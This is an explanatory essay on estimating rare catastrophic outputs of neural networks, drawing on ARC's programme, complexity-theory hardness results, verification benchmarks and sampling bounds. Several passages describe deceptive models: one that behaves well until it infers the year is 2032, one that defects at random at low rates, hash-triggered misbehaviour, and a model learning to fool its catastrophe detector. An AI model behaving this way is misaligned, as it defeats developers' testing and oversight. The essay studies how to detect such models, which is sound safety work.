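# Computational limits on estimating how a neural network behaves, and when rough estimates are good enough

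## The quantity to be estimated and the meanings of "accurate"

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a machine-learning model will produce a specified kind of output that is too rare to turn up in tests. It matters for AI safety because training adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers that determine what it computes) to achieve a good average score over many examples, and a failure on one input in a trillion barely changes that average. Much of the work on the problem comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on the theory of keeping advanced AI systems safe. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, implies that no efficient method can compute such probabilities accurately for every network, given an assumption that nearly everyone in the field accepts. How much this result matters depends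 on what "accurately" means.

### The engineering assistant

The usual example comes from *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI engineering assistant, M, reads a project description x and proposes an action, M(x). Its developers want it to help with all sorts of projects but never to propose a doomsday device. ARC uses "catastrophic" only for behaviour that must not happen even once in the real world, such as destroying all life on Earth. The term doesn't cover lesser but still serious harms, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

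To turn the worry into a number, suppose the developers also have a catastrophe detector C, a program that reads the proposed action and returns 1 if it counts as catastrophic and 0 otherwise, and a stated distribution D from which the project descriptions come. The target probability is then

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) states the problem in this form for any model and any formally specifiable yes-or-no property of its outputs. For a vague property such as "the model writes buggy code", the paper suggests passing the output to GPT-4, asking whether the code contains bugs, and checking whether the reply ends in YES. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the same work, Hilton points out that the form also covers models that use randomness, since one can treat the model's coin flips as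 extra bits of the input.

Everything depends on the detector C, and ARC does not claim to know how to build a good one. ARC wants a detector that has a reasonable chance of catching any catastrophe M might propose, with few enough false alarms that some useful M would almost never set it off. In ARC's default design, the detector is a weaker AI system that the developers trust. To make up for its weakness, the developers let this system take longer than M did, question M about parts of the action, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it does not understand.

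Even a very low chance of detection can be useful. A thief who almost always fools the sensors might fail once in a trillion attempts, and a good enough estimator would register even that small probability. The scheme fails if C has no chance of recognising some type of catastrophe and M has learned this, because a malign M could then cause only that type and look harmless. It also fails if harmless models set off false alarms more often than malign ones are caught. ARC has not made the detector a priority because it thinks the estimation step is more likely to fail. This is a judgement about research strategy, not evidence that a good C can be built, so p is best read as the probability that C flags an output.

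ARC assumes that running C on every action and blocking the ones it flags would take too many resources. It adds that in a high-stakes situation, blocking an action could itself be catastrophic if there is no safe alternative.

### Why anyone wants the number

The common remedy for rare failures is adversarial training. A red team (people or programs that try to break the system) searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developers train the model on those inputs until it stops. This corrects only the failures that somebody has found. Users will try things the red team never thought of, and some will search harder than it did. People often jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safety training) shortly after its release. Wu and Hilton add that robustness to one search method generally transfers poorly to others. Rare failures also matter when nobody is looking for them,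 because a deployed model may process far more inputs than it saw in training, and the mix of inputs may shift so that rare cases become common.

The hardest case is a deceptive model, one that behaves well when it detects a possible test so that it can do harm later. Hilton describes a model that internally infers the current year from every input. Before 2032 it does exactly what its developers want, and from 2032 it does something completely different. To catch this by testing, the red team has to produce an input from which the model infers that the year is 2032. Changing the dates on newspaper articles will probably not be enough, since a capable model will detect that other details do not fit. A malign model might not need to distinguish tests from real use. It could act at random, with a probability low enough to get through training but high enough that it acts at some point in a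 much longer deployment.

Knowing p would make the red team's task easier, because the team would need only a distribution that contains some convincing inputs, rather than a specific convincing input. For the 2032 model, Hilton suggests randomising the details nobody can guess, such as the name of the president, in the hope that a tiny fraction of the resulting documents look right. Random sampling would almost surely miss that fraction, but a method that deduced p from the network's internals would not have to find one of those documents. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the main advantage over testing from outside is that the developers do not need to have even one input on which the model behaves catastrophically.

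ARC argues that p separates deceptive models from harmless ones because catastrophic actions are complicated. A harmless model would almost never design a doomsday device by accident. A deceptive model would design one whenever it mistook a test for a real situation, and it would probably make that mistake sometimes, however good its judgement. Its p would then be much larger than the harmless model's, though both may be far too small for testing to detect.

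The argument depends on the choice of D. If the model fails catastrophically on only one input, and D gives that input no weight, p is zero even though the model is dangerous. Spreading D evenly over all possible inputs formally avoids this problem, because every catastrophic input then has some weight. But the catastrophic inputs in such a D may be nothing like the ones the model will receive in use.

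### One function and its average

If C is a neural network, then M followed by C is a longer neural network, C∘M, which takes a project description and outputs 0 or 1. The average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the fraction of the time it is 1, so p is the average output of C∘M over D, or E[C(M(x))].

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a 2025 restatement of the programme, sketches a training scheme based on this expression. The scheme adjusts D to raise the average and, at the same time, adjusts M to lower it. One familiar weakness is that an M cleverer than C could learn to fool C. The other is that the developers need to estimate the average repeatedly during training, and random sampling is extremely slow at this when catastrophes are rare.

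The rewriting also removes all the details specific to assistants and doomsday devices, leaving a function that a computer can evaluate quickly and a question about its average. Complexity theorists have studied that question since the 1970s, mostly for logical formulas rather than networks.

### Five things an estimate could deliver

Suppose an estimator returns a number q for the true probability p. "Accurate" could mean any of the following. If p = 10⁻¹², the estimate q = 0 is very accurate under some of these meanings and very inaccurate under others.

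| What the estimator delivers | Condition | Does the answer 0 pass when p = 10⁻¹²? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact value | q = p | No |
| A small additive error | q lies within ε of p | Yes, for every ε of 10⁻¹² or more |
| A small relative error | q lies between p/(1+δ) and (1+δ)p, for a small δ such as 0.1 | No, whatever δ is |
| The right order of magnitude | q lies between p/10 and 10p | No |
| A bare verdict | "zero" if p = 0, "not zero" otherwise | No |

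An estimate of 0 has an additive error of at most one part in a trillion whether p is 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰, but the two probabilities call for different decisions. If an assistant handles a billion requests a day and they resemble D, the first probability means about one flagged proposal every thousand days, and the second means one in more than two hundred million years. A forum post, *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, makes the same point with a lock that opens on a single combination. Guessing that a random combination never opens the lock gives a tiny squared error but no information about the lock.

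Additive error can rank a less useful estimate above a more useful one. If p = 10⁻¹², an estimate of 3 × 10⁻¹² is off by a factor of three, which would be excellent for most purposes, but its additive error is twice that of an estimate of 0.

Relative error does not have this defect, because it compares q and p by their ratio. If q must lie within a fixed factor of p, then q is zero exactly when p is. So a relative-error guarantee, even one as loose as a factor of ten or a million, is always enough to determine whether p is zero. An additive guarantee is enough only when ε is smaller than the smallest non-zero value that p could take.

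Researchers who score estimators in experiments have had to choose among these meanings too. Wu and Hilton rejected squared error because it would barely register an estimate of 10⁻¹⁰ for a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. They used the Itakura–Saito loss instead, a formula that depends only on the ratio:

loss = p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when q = p. It is about 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, and it grows without limit as q shrinks towards zero. Because many of their methods often returned exactly 0, where the loss is undefined, they applied a fitted correction to every method's outputs before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting the correction requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real deployment. Their replacement gives an answer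 of 0 a large but finite penalty and lets the evaluator set how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. None of the five meanings captures the reason for that setting, which is that the worse error depends on who is asking. An estimate that is too low can hide a real failure, while one that is too high raises false alarms or sends auditors to the wrong place.

### The vocabulary of hardness

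Complexity theorists judge a method by how its running time grows with the size n of the problem. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) lays out the convention they use. A method is efficient, or runs in polynomial time, if its number of steps stays below some polynomial in n, such as n², and inefficient if the number grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, and for n = 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before any computer finishes. The convention gives absurd results in some cases (a method that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps counts as efficient), but it has matched practice often enough for the field to keep it.

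P is, roughly, the class of problems that some efficient method solves, such as multiplication. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, whether or not they are easy to find. A completed Sudoku, for example, is quick to verify, however long it took to complete. Everything in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP is larger, but Aaronson reports that essentially all complexity theorists assume it is, since otherwise any problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently could also be solved efficiently. The hardness results for estimating p depend on this assumption or a closely related one.

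#P, pronounced "sharp P", replaces "is there a solution?" with "how many are there?". Take the formula "a OR b", where a and b can each be true or false. It has a satisfying assignment, which answers the NP question. Three of the four possible assignments satisfy it, which answers the #P question and also means that a random assignment satisfies it with probability 3/4.

BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve using coin flips, with at most a one-in-three chance of error on any input. One such problem is testing whether two long algebraic expressions are equal, which can be done by plugging in random numbers and comparing the results. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as needed. The class matters here because sampling also uses randomness, so a hardness result about deterministic methods alone would not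 apply to it.

A reduction efficiently translates one problem into another so that an answer to the second yields an answer to the first. For example, one can turn any Sudoku grid into a logical formula that has a satisfying assignment exactly when the grid has a solution, so a fast method for formulas would also be a fast method for Sudoku. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Computational Complexity* recounts Cook and Levin's discovery that there are some easily checkable problems to which all the others reduce. The classic example is deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and #P-hard if every problem in #P does.

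Worst-case hardness of this sort means that no efficient method succeeds on every instance, including contrived ones. Most instances may still be easy. For example, nobody knows an efficient way to factor large numbers in general, but half of all whole numbers are even and so have 2 as an obvious factor. An average-case result concerns instances drawn from a stated distribution, such as networks with randomly chosen weights. Trained networks don't fit neatly into either the worst-case or the average-case description.

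### The objection and ARC's reply

ARC itself raises the objection that accurately estimating the average output of an efficiently computable function is at least NP-hard. C∘M is such a function, so a general method for accurately estimating p is probably out of reach. ARC replies that its purpose does not require accuracy in that sense. To tell a deceptive model from a harmless one, an estimator has to detect that there are conditions under which the model would deliberately do harm. It does not have to estimate the chance that a harmless model causes a catastrophe by mistake. But deciding whether any such conditions exist is close to deciding whether p is zero, which for an arbitrary network is as hard as deciding whether a formula has a satisfying assignment. The reply can therefore succeed only if the networks that matter are not arbitrary, or if an estimate can be useful without being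 right about every one of them.

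## Why the exact probability cannot be computed efficiently

A formula with three clauses is enough to show why deciding whether p is zero can be so hard. We can translate the formula into a small neural network that outputs 1 on the assignments that satisfy the formula and 0 on the rest. The network consists of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which most research on checking networks assumes. A ReLU multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

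### Turning a formula into a network

The Alignment Research Center gives this example of a 3-CNF, an AND of clauses, each of which is an OR of at most three variables or negated variables:

(x₁ or not x₃ or x₄) and (not x₂ or x₃ or not x₅) and (x₂ or not x₄ or x₅)

Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. An OR fails only when all its parts are false, so the first clause fails only when x₁ = 0, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 0. A single ReLU can detect that:

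v₁ = ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₄)

The sum in the brackets is 1 when the clause fails and 0 or less for every other combination, so v₁ is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The same recipe gives a unit for each of the other clauses:

v₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₅ − x₃ − 1)

v₃ = ReLU(x₄ − x₂ − x₅)

One more ReLU combines them:

output = ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃)

The output is 1 when every clause holds, and a single failure is enough to bring it down to 0.

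Now let D be five fair coin flips, one per variable, so that all 32 assignments are equally likely. Each clause fails on 4 of them, because a failure fixes three variables and leaves two free. No two clauses fail together: v₁ = 1 requires x₃ = 1 while v₂ = 1 requires x₃ = 0, and in the same way x₂ separates v₂ from v₃ and x₄ separates v₁ from v₃. So 12 assignments fail, 20 succeed, and p = 20/32 = 5/8. (Multiplying the clauses' separate chances of holding, as if they were unrelated, would give about 0.67.)

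Adding up the failures works here only because they never overlap. If they did, correcting the sum would mean going through combinations of clauses, and m clauses have 2ᵐ combinations. Translating a formula into a network takes little computation, even when the formula is long. A formula with 1,000 clauses becomes a network with 1,001 ReLUs, which a computer can write down almost instantly.

The probability p is above zero exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment, so an efficient method for deciding whether p is zero would solve 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem for 3-CNFs, which is NP-hard. If the formula has n variables, it has p times 2ⁿ satisfying assignments, so an efficient method for computing p exactly would solve the counting problem #3-SAT, which is #P-hard. If the network is C∘M, it represents an assistant that does something catastrophic whenever its input satisfies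 a particular formula.

### Networks that take real numbers

Most published theorems are about verification, the yes-or-no question of whether any input in an allowed region leads a given network to a bad output. The inputs are usually real numbers, and the translation above fails for them. If every variable is ½, all three clause units output 0 and the network outputs 1. The same happens for any formula with three variables in every clause, even if the formula is unsatisfiable.

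A proof therefore needs an extra component that rejects everything except 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues designed one for *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced a verification program and tested it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They claimed that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning that the problem is NP-hard and also belongs to NP. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, accepted the claim but found mistakes in both halves of the proof. The component that was supposed to reject intermediate values let through every number between 0 and 1. Their replacement uses two ReLUs to compute |x − ½| − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues later repaired the component in a slightly different way.)

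The other mistake concerned membership in NP, which requires a short certificate that can be checked quickly. Katz and colleagues had proposed the bad input itself as the certificate, but they gave no limit on how many digits it might need. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Fixing that list makes every unit linear, so linear programming, an efficient method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can determine whether some allowed input matches the list and leads to a bad output.

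Sälzer and Lange also showed that very small networks are enough for hardness. One hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) and one output will do. For the five-variable formula, their construction has 13 hidden ReLUs, two per variable and one per clause, and computes

y = |x₁ − ½| + |x₂ − ½| + |x₃ − ½| + |x₄ − ½| + |x₅ − ½| − v₁ − v₂ − v₃

With inputs between 0 and 1, each variable adds at most ½ to y, and adds that much only at 0 or 1. Any failed clause subtracts from y, so y can reach 5/2 only at a satisfying assignment. In a deeper construction, the weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number, both chosen freely.

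A bad input can exist even when p is zero, so a theorem about whether bad inputs exist does not automatically apply to p. In the 13-unit network, y reaches 5/2 only at isolated points, so if D is uniform over real inputs between 0 and 1, p is zero whether or not the formula is satisfiable. This problem disappears if bad outputs are defined as those strictly above some threshold. ReLU networks are continuous, so if one input produces an output above the threshold, nearby inputs do too, and together they have positive probability. The problem also doesn't arise for language models, because their inputs are strings of discrete tokens.

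Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, round the inputs to a finite grid and prove that counting the grid points that lead to a bad output is #P-complete (#P-hard and in #P). An NP-complete problem does not always have a #P-complete counting version, but this one does because the translation pairs each satisfying assignment with exactly one bad input, so the two counts are equal. Marzari and colleagues take the translation from Katz and colleagues, but the pairing needs a repaired component because the original would count extra grid points as bad inputs.

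Language models are transformers, a more complicated design than a plain ReLU network. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) covers the problem of deciding whether any input sequence makes a transformer encoder accept. For some idealised classes of encoder with no limit on sequence length, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case, however long it runs. Limiting the length makes the problem decidable but still hard. Fixed-width arithmetic, in which numbers have a set number of digits as they do in real computers, also makes it decidable for encoders whose position markers repeat periodically, though the general method might take exponential time or worse. Deployed models have a maximum input length, so the undecidability result does not apply to them, but the hardness result still matters.

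### Which restrictions remove the hardness

The difficulty comes from the number of combinations of ReLUs that can be on or off. A network without ReLUs or similar units computes a single linear map, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that the standard verification questions then become linear programs. But such a network can do very little. Sälzer and Lange point out that a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs also makes the problem efficiently solvable, because one can solve a linear program for each on-off combination. With k ReLUs there are 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 ReLUs.

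Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, study networks with few inputs or few layers. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. With d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each, there are at most roughly n to the power h × d regions. A brute-force method can go through every region, which takes polynomial time if d and h stay constant as the network grows.

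Keeping only the number of inputs or only the number of layers constant is not enough, because verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and many inputs, and for networks with one input and many layers. Froese and colleagues also show that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time must grow in proportion to d, so no algorithm can improve much on brute force. This result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case.

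Computing p can be hard even when verification is easy. If a network has no ReLUs, its inputs are coin flips, and its output counts as bad when it falls below a threshold, then computing p means counting the strings of 0s and 1s that satisfy one linear inequality. This is the counting version of the knapsack problem, a standard #P-hard problem.

### How far exact tools get

Researchers have built verification tools anyway, and they test them against one another every year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports how seven tools did on 25 sets of problems. Each tool ran on a single rented machine, with at most six hours per set. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The table gives some results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

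| Problem set | Network | Question | Time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | Does the advice to the pilot satisfy a safety rule? | 116 seconds each | 186 of 186 |
| SAT ReLU | Up to 35,000 parameters, up to 100 inputs | Is the 3-SAT formula inside the network satisfiable? | 6 hours for the set | 100 of 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | Can a slight change to an image change its label? | 100 seconds each | 129 of 200 |
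| Vision transformers | About 70,000 parameters, 2 or 3 layers | Can a slight change to an image change its label? | 100 seconds each | 125 of 200 |
| VGG16 | 138 million parameters | Can changes to one or more pixels change the label? | 6 hours for the set | 18 of 18 |

The CIFAR-100 and transformer figures look worse partly because the people who proposed those sets had removed problems that simpler methods could solve. Still, the number of parameters clearly doesn't predict difficulty well. The best tools first work out the range of values that each unit can take over the region. A ReLU whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative behaves linearly there. The tools then split the problem into cases for the remaining units. A small region around one image may leave few of these, even in a huge network.

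Another problem set in the competition, Relusplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more unsettled ReLUs, which makes the same question harder to answer. α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that set, and the next-best tool solved 35%.

The organisers scored the competition under two rules for accepting a counterexample, because computers round numbers differently and an input that broke a specification on one machine sometimes satisfied it on another. One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling inputs and refining the most extreme ones, so it can't prove that no bad input exists. Under the more lenient rule, the organisers marked 437 of its answers as incorrect or unsupported, while the next-highest number for any tool was 20.

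Exact counting is much further behind than verification. Marzari and colleagues' exact method uses a verifier to check whether a region contains any bad input and whether it contains any good one. If it contains both, the method cuts the region in half and repeats the checks on each half. On networks with two inputs and 64 ReLUs, this took between three and four hours on a desktop computer. On networks with five inputs, including ACAS Xu, it had not finished after 24 hours. Those times date from 2023, and the method can use any verifier, so a faster one would shorten them.

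CountingProVe, an approximate method, repeatedly cuts the region so that roughly half of the sampled bad inputs fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. When the region is small enough, it counts the bad inputs exactly and scales the result back up. For one ACAS Xu network, it took four hours to place the share of bad inputs between 2.35% and 5.22%, with at least 99% confidence. An interval this wide is informative for a failure rate of a few per cent, but it could not distinguish a p of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻³.

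An AI assistant and its detector would be far too large and varied in their inputs for these tools to handle. Large language models have many billions of parameters, and D would have to cover the full range of project descriptions that users might submit, whereas most of the competition problems concern a narrow region, such as slight variations of one image.

### What a worst-case theorem leaves open

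NP-hardness is a property of a family of problems, so it does not rule out a fast, correct program for a single network. Such a program could simply print that network's p, although someone would have to know p to write it. The theorems also do not rule out a method that works on the networks people actually train and fails or runs slowly only on contrived ones.

The competition results show how large the difference can be. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so the bound on its number of regions is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. Three tools still answered all 186 questions about these networks within the two-minute limit. Three tools also solved every problem in the SAT ReLU set, where the largest formulas have 100 variables and so about 10³⁰ assignments. These formulas were random, though, and solving them is little evidence that the tools could solve formulas chosen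 to be hard.

Soltanalian (2026), in the technical report *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, argues that hard networks stay hard when their weights are slightly disturbed, so the hardness does not depend on weights that line up exactly. The proof uses formulas for which either some assignment satisfies every clause or every assignment breaks at least a tenth of them. Telling these two kinds of formula apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian translates each formula into a network whose highest possible output is a third of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. The gap in highest output between the two kinds therefore grows in proportion to the number of clauses, m.

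Soltanalian then adds independent random noise, with a standard deviation of 1/2048, to every weight and constant. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to m, but the chance that it closes the gap and changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). Therefore, if an exact verifier ran in polynomial time on average over the noise for every original network, every problem in NP would be in BPP, contrary to a standard assumption.

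An adversary still picks the original network in this argument, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. The competition results do not show that they are usually easy either, because the networks tested are small by current standards and people propose the problems with existing tools in mind. Training may well produce networks that are much easier to verify than the worst case, but neither the argument nor the competition results establish this for a large language model and a broad D.

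## Which approximations are easy and which are hard

Most developers would not ask for an exact value of p, and some approximations take little computation. Sampling can estimate p within a small additive error for any network, and the number of runs needed does not depend on the network's size. But a developer worried about a rare event needs a small relative error, or at least a reliable way to tell whether p is zero, and both are much harder to get.

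### What sampling gives

To estimate p by sampling, draw n inputs independently from D, run C∘M on each one, and let q be the fraction of runs that return 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, gives

Pr[|q − p| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Setting ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), so about 18,400 runs are enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many ReLUs the network has. The number of runs grows as 1/ε², so each extra decimal place takes 100 times as many, and an error of 10⁻⁶ takes about 1.8 trillion.

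Relative error depends on the number of hits, meaning runs that return 1. The expected number of hits in n runs is np, and when p is small the standard deviation is about √(np). As a fraction of p, the standard error is therefore about 1/√(np), so getting it down to 10% takes about 100 hits. That means about 10⁸ runs if p = 10⁻⁶, and about 10¹⁴ if p = 10⁻¹². A developer who doesn't know p can keep sampling until there have been 100 hits.

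A standard error describes the typical size of an error, and guaranteeing a limit on the error with high probability takes more runs. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, 3 ln(2/δ)/(ε²p) runs are enough to keep the relative error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For a 10% error with 95% confidence at p = 10⁻⁶, that is about 1.1 billion runs. The factor of 1/p comes from a general rule, given in *DNF Counting and Unreliability* (Oveis Gharan, 2026), that the number of samples grows with the variance of a single sample divided by the square of its mean. Here that ratio is (1 − p)/p, which is close to 1/p for a rare event.

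Often there are no hits. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n clean runs, a developer can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n. Hilton gives a billion runs as an example of a testing budget, and a billion clean runs would put p below about 3 × 10⁻⁹. That may not be low enough, because even rare behaviours will occur when people query models billions of times a day, as Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. At a billion queries a day, a p of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would mean about three flagged outputs daily.

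### Methods that see only inputs and outputs

Choosing the inputs more cleverly does not help if the method gets only a 0 or a 1 for each input. The Alignment Research Center describes a function on N possible inputs that is either 0 everywhere or 1 on a single input. Whatever rule the method uses to choose inputs, even one that depends on earlier answers, its first k choices are the same whether or not the hidden input exists, as long as every answer is 0. If an adversary picks the hidden input at random, it is among those k with probability k/N, so a 50% chance of finding it takes N/2 runs.

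In that example p is 0 or 1/N. For a larger p, the adversary can hide pN inputs at random. Each input the method tries is one of them with probability p, so the chance of finding one within k runs is at most kp. A 95% chance of finding one therefore takes at least 0.95/p runs. Random sampling takes about 3/p, so no strategy can improve on it by more than a factor of about three.

This lower bound does not cover every method called "black-box". Wu and Hilton class the importance-sampling methods they tested as black-box, but these use gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Hilton concedes that the line between black-box methods and others is a little arbitrary. Gradients would not help find a hidden input in the example above, because the adversary can make the output constant everywhere else.

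Hidden inputs of this sort are easy to build. Hilton's example uses a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a quick way to find an input whose hash begins with a long string of zeros. If a model misbehaved only when the hash of its input began with 60 zeros, testers would do little better than guessing, even if they knew the hash function. But someone who found the hash check in the weights could reasonably estimate p at about 2⁻⁶⁰ without finding a bad input.

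### Why reading the weights does not help in the worst case

The figure of 2⁻⁶⁰ assumes that the hash function behaves like a series of coin flips, and an estimator with a worst-case guarantee can't rely on such assumptions. Suppose an estimator reads the weights of any network and always returns a q within a factor K of p. Then q is zero exactly when p is zero, so running the estimator on networks translated from 3-CNFs solves 3-SAT. This holds for any K, so guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ is NP-hard, just like guaranteeing one within 10%.

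If the estimator is efficient and deterministic, then P = NP. If it is efficient but uses coin flips and is right at least two-thirds of the time, then every problem in NP is in BPP, which complexity theorists also consider very unlikely.

A loose guarantee is also nearly as powerful as a tight one. Trevisan (2008), in *Notes for Lecture 6*, joins k copies of a formula with ANDs, giving each copy its own variables. If a random assignment satisfies the original with probability p, it satisfies the combined formula with probability pᵏ. If an estimate of pᵏ is accurate to within a factor K, its k-th root estimates p to within a factor K^(1/k). With 25 copies, an estimator accurate only to within a factor of 10 can therefore estimate p to within 10%. If the estimator is accurate only to within a factor of 10¹⁰⁰, 2,416 copies are enough to reach the same accuracy.

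The trick works only if the estimator's guarantee holds for extremely small probabilities. If p = 10⁻¹², 25 copies have a combined probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰, so copying does not help an estimator that is reliable only down to 10⁻²⁰.

### Whether anything can detect rare events much faster than sampling

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time methods, but not slower methods that are still far faster than sampling. For example, at p = 10⁻¹², a method that took √(1/p) steps would need about a million steps, while sampling needs trillions of runs. To rule out such a speed-up in the worst case, we need a stronger assumption about satisfiability.

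Trying every assignment decides whether a CNF (an AND of clauses of any width) on m variables is satisfiable in about 2ᵐ steps. Vassilevska Williams notes in *Some Open Problems in Fine-Grained Complexity* that no known method takes 2^((1−d)m) steps, times a polynomial in the formula's size, for any fixed d above 0. Faster methods exist when every clause has at most k literals (variables or negated variables). Williams lists one in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis* that takes about 2^(m − m/k) steps, so its advantage shrinks as k grows. The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is that this happens to every method, so no single d above 0 works for all k.

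Suppose a detector for rare events takes as input a network and a number b, with the promise that p is either 0 or at least b. The detector always reports correctly which case holds, and its running time is at most (1/b)^(1−d) times a polynomial in the size of the network, for some fixed d > 0. We can use it to decide satisfiability as follows.

1. Take any CNF on m variables with at most k literals per clause, and translate it into a network. The translation uses one ReLU per clause whatever the width: the unit adds up the false literals and subtracts k′ − 1, where k′ is the number of literals in that clause.
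2. Let D be m fair coin flips. Each assignment then has probability 2⁻ᵐ, so p is either 0 or at least 2⁻ᵐ, and the promise holds with b = 2⁻ᵐ.
3. Run the detector. Its verdict says whether the formula is satisfiable, and it arrives within 2^((1−d)m) steps times a polynomial.

The same d works for every k, which contradicts SETH. Sampling makes the same distinction with 95% confidence in about 3/b runs. So if SETH is true, no detector that works on every network can improve on sampling by a fixed power of 1/b.

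The derivation is sound, but it needs wide clauses. *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (Gaspers, 2019) reports a randomised method for 3-SAT that takes about 1.307ᵐ steps for m variables. With 40 variables, that is about 45,000 steps, ignoring polynomial factors, compared with about 1.1 trillion possible assignments. So for networks translated from 3-CNFs, a method that uses the formula is already much faster than sampling.

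SETH is also a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. The University of Washington's *CSE599 Spring 2024 Notes* (2024) call it less robust than the ordinary Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns only 3-SAT, but say the evidence for it is nearly as strong. Much of that evidence comes from failed attempts to find faster algorithms. Gaspers points out that after more than fifty years of work on satisfiability, nobody has found a method for general CNFs that takes even 1.9999ᵐ steps.

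Sampling is randomised and occasionally errs, so a fair comparison has to allow other detectors to do the same, and the hypothesis then has to cover randomised methods too. The argument also applies only to classical computers, because quantum search can go through 2ᵐ assignments in about 2^(m/2) steps.

Finally, the result concerns growing m and shrinking b, so it sets no minimum detection time for a particular b, such as 10⁻¹². It also does not rule out a method that is always a million times faster than sampling, since a million is a constant and not a power of 1/b.

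The Black-Box Hypothesis, which Barak and colleagues introduced in 2012, is a broader claim about the value of looking inside a circuit (a program built from logic gates). Under this hypothesis, if an efficient method can read a circuit and answer a yes-or-no question about the function that the circuit computes, then an efficient method can also answer the question by running the circuit on chosen inputs, given a limit on the circuit's size. A proof would imply that P ≠ NP, so nobody expects one soon.

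Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, ask what would follow if the hypothesis were false. They consider questions whose answer flips when the function changes on any one of a great many inputs. For example, if a function is always 0, changing its output on any input changes the answer to "Is p zero?" If reading the circuit made such a question easy, circuits of less than exponential size could solve circuit satisfiability. Polynomial size would be enough if the question depended only on how many inputs give 1, as questions about p do. They conjecture that the hypothesis fails exactly when circuit satisfiability is easy.

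### Approximate counting lies between NP and #P

Estimating p within a small relative error is NP-hard, but it is probably much easier than computing p exactly. Stockmeyer proved in 1983 that an efficient randomised method can make such an estimate using an NP oracle, an imaginary device that instantly answers any question in NP.

The idea resembles estimating the size of a crowd by having everyone still standing toss a coin each round and sit down on tails. If about 50 people are still standing after ten rounds, the crowd probably had about 50,000 people. For a formula, random conditions on the variables replace the coin tosses. One simple condition is "x₂, x₅ and x₉ contain an even number of 1s", which half of all assignments meet.

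In Trevisan's version of the proof, the basic step tests whether a formula has roughly 2ᵏ satisfying assignments, for k of at least 6. It adds k − 5 random conditions and asks the oracle whether at least 48 satisfying assignments meet all of them. The expected number that do is at least 64 if the formula has 2^(k+1) or more satisfying assignments, and below 32 if it has fewer than 2ᵏ. The random conditions are independent enough that the answer is right at least three-quarters of the time, and a majority vote over repeated tests makes errors rare. Running the test for each k in order estimates the count to within a factor of 2, and the copying trick then makes the estimate more precise.

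So a perfect verifier would be enough to build a good estimator. Some practical counters for CNF formulas work this way, using a satisfiability solver in place of the oracle. CountingProVe does something similar for networks, using a verifier.

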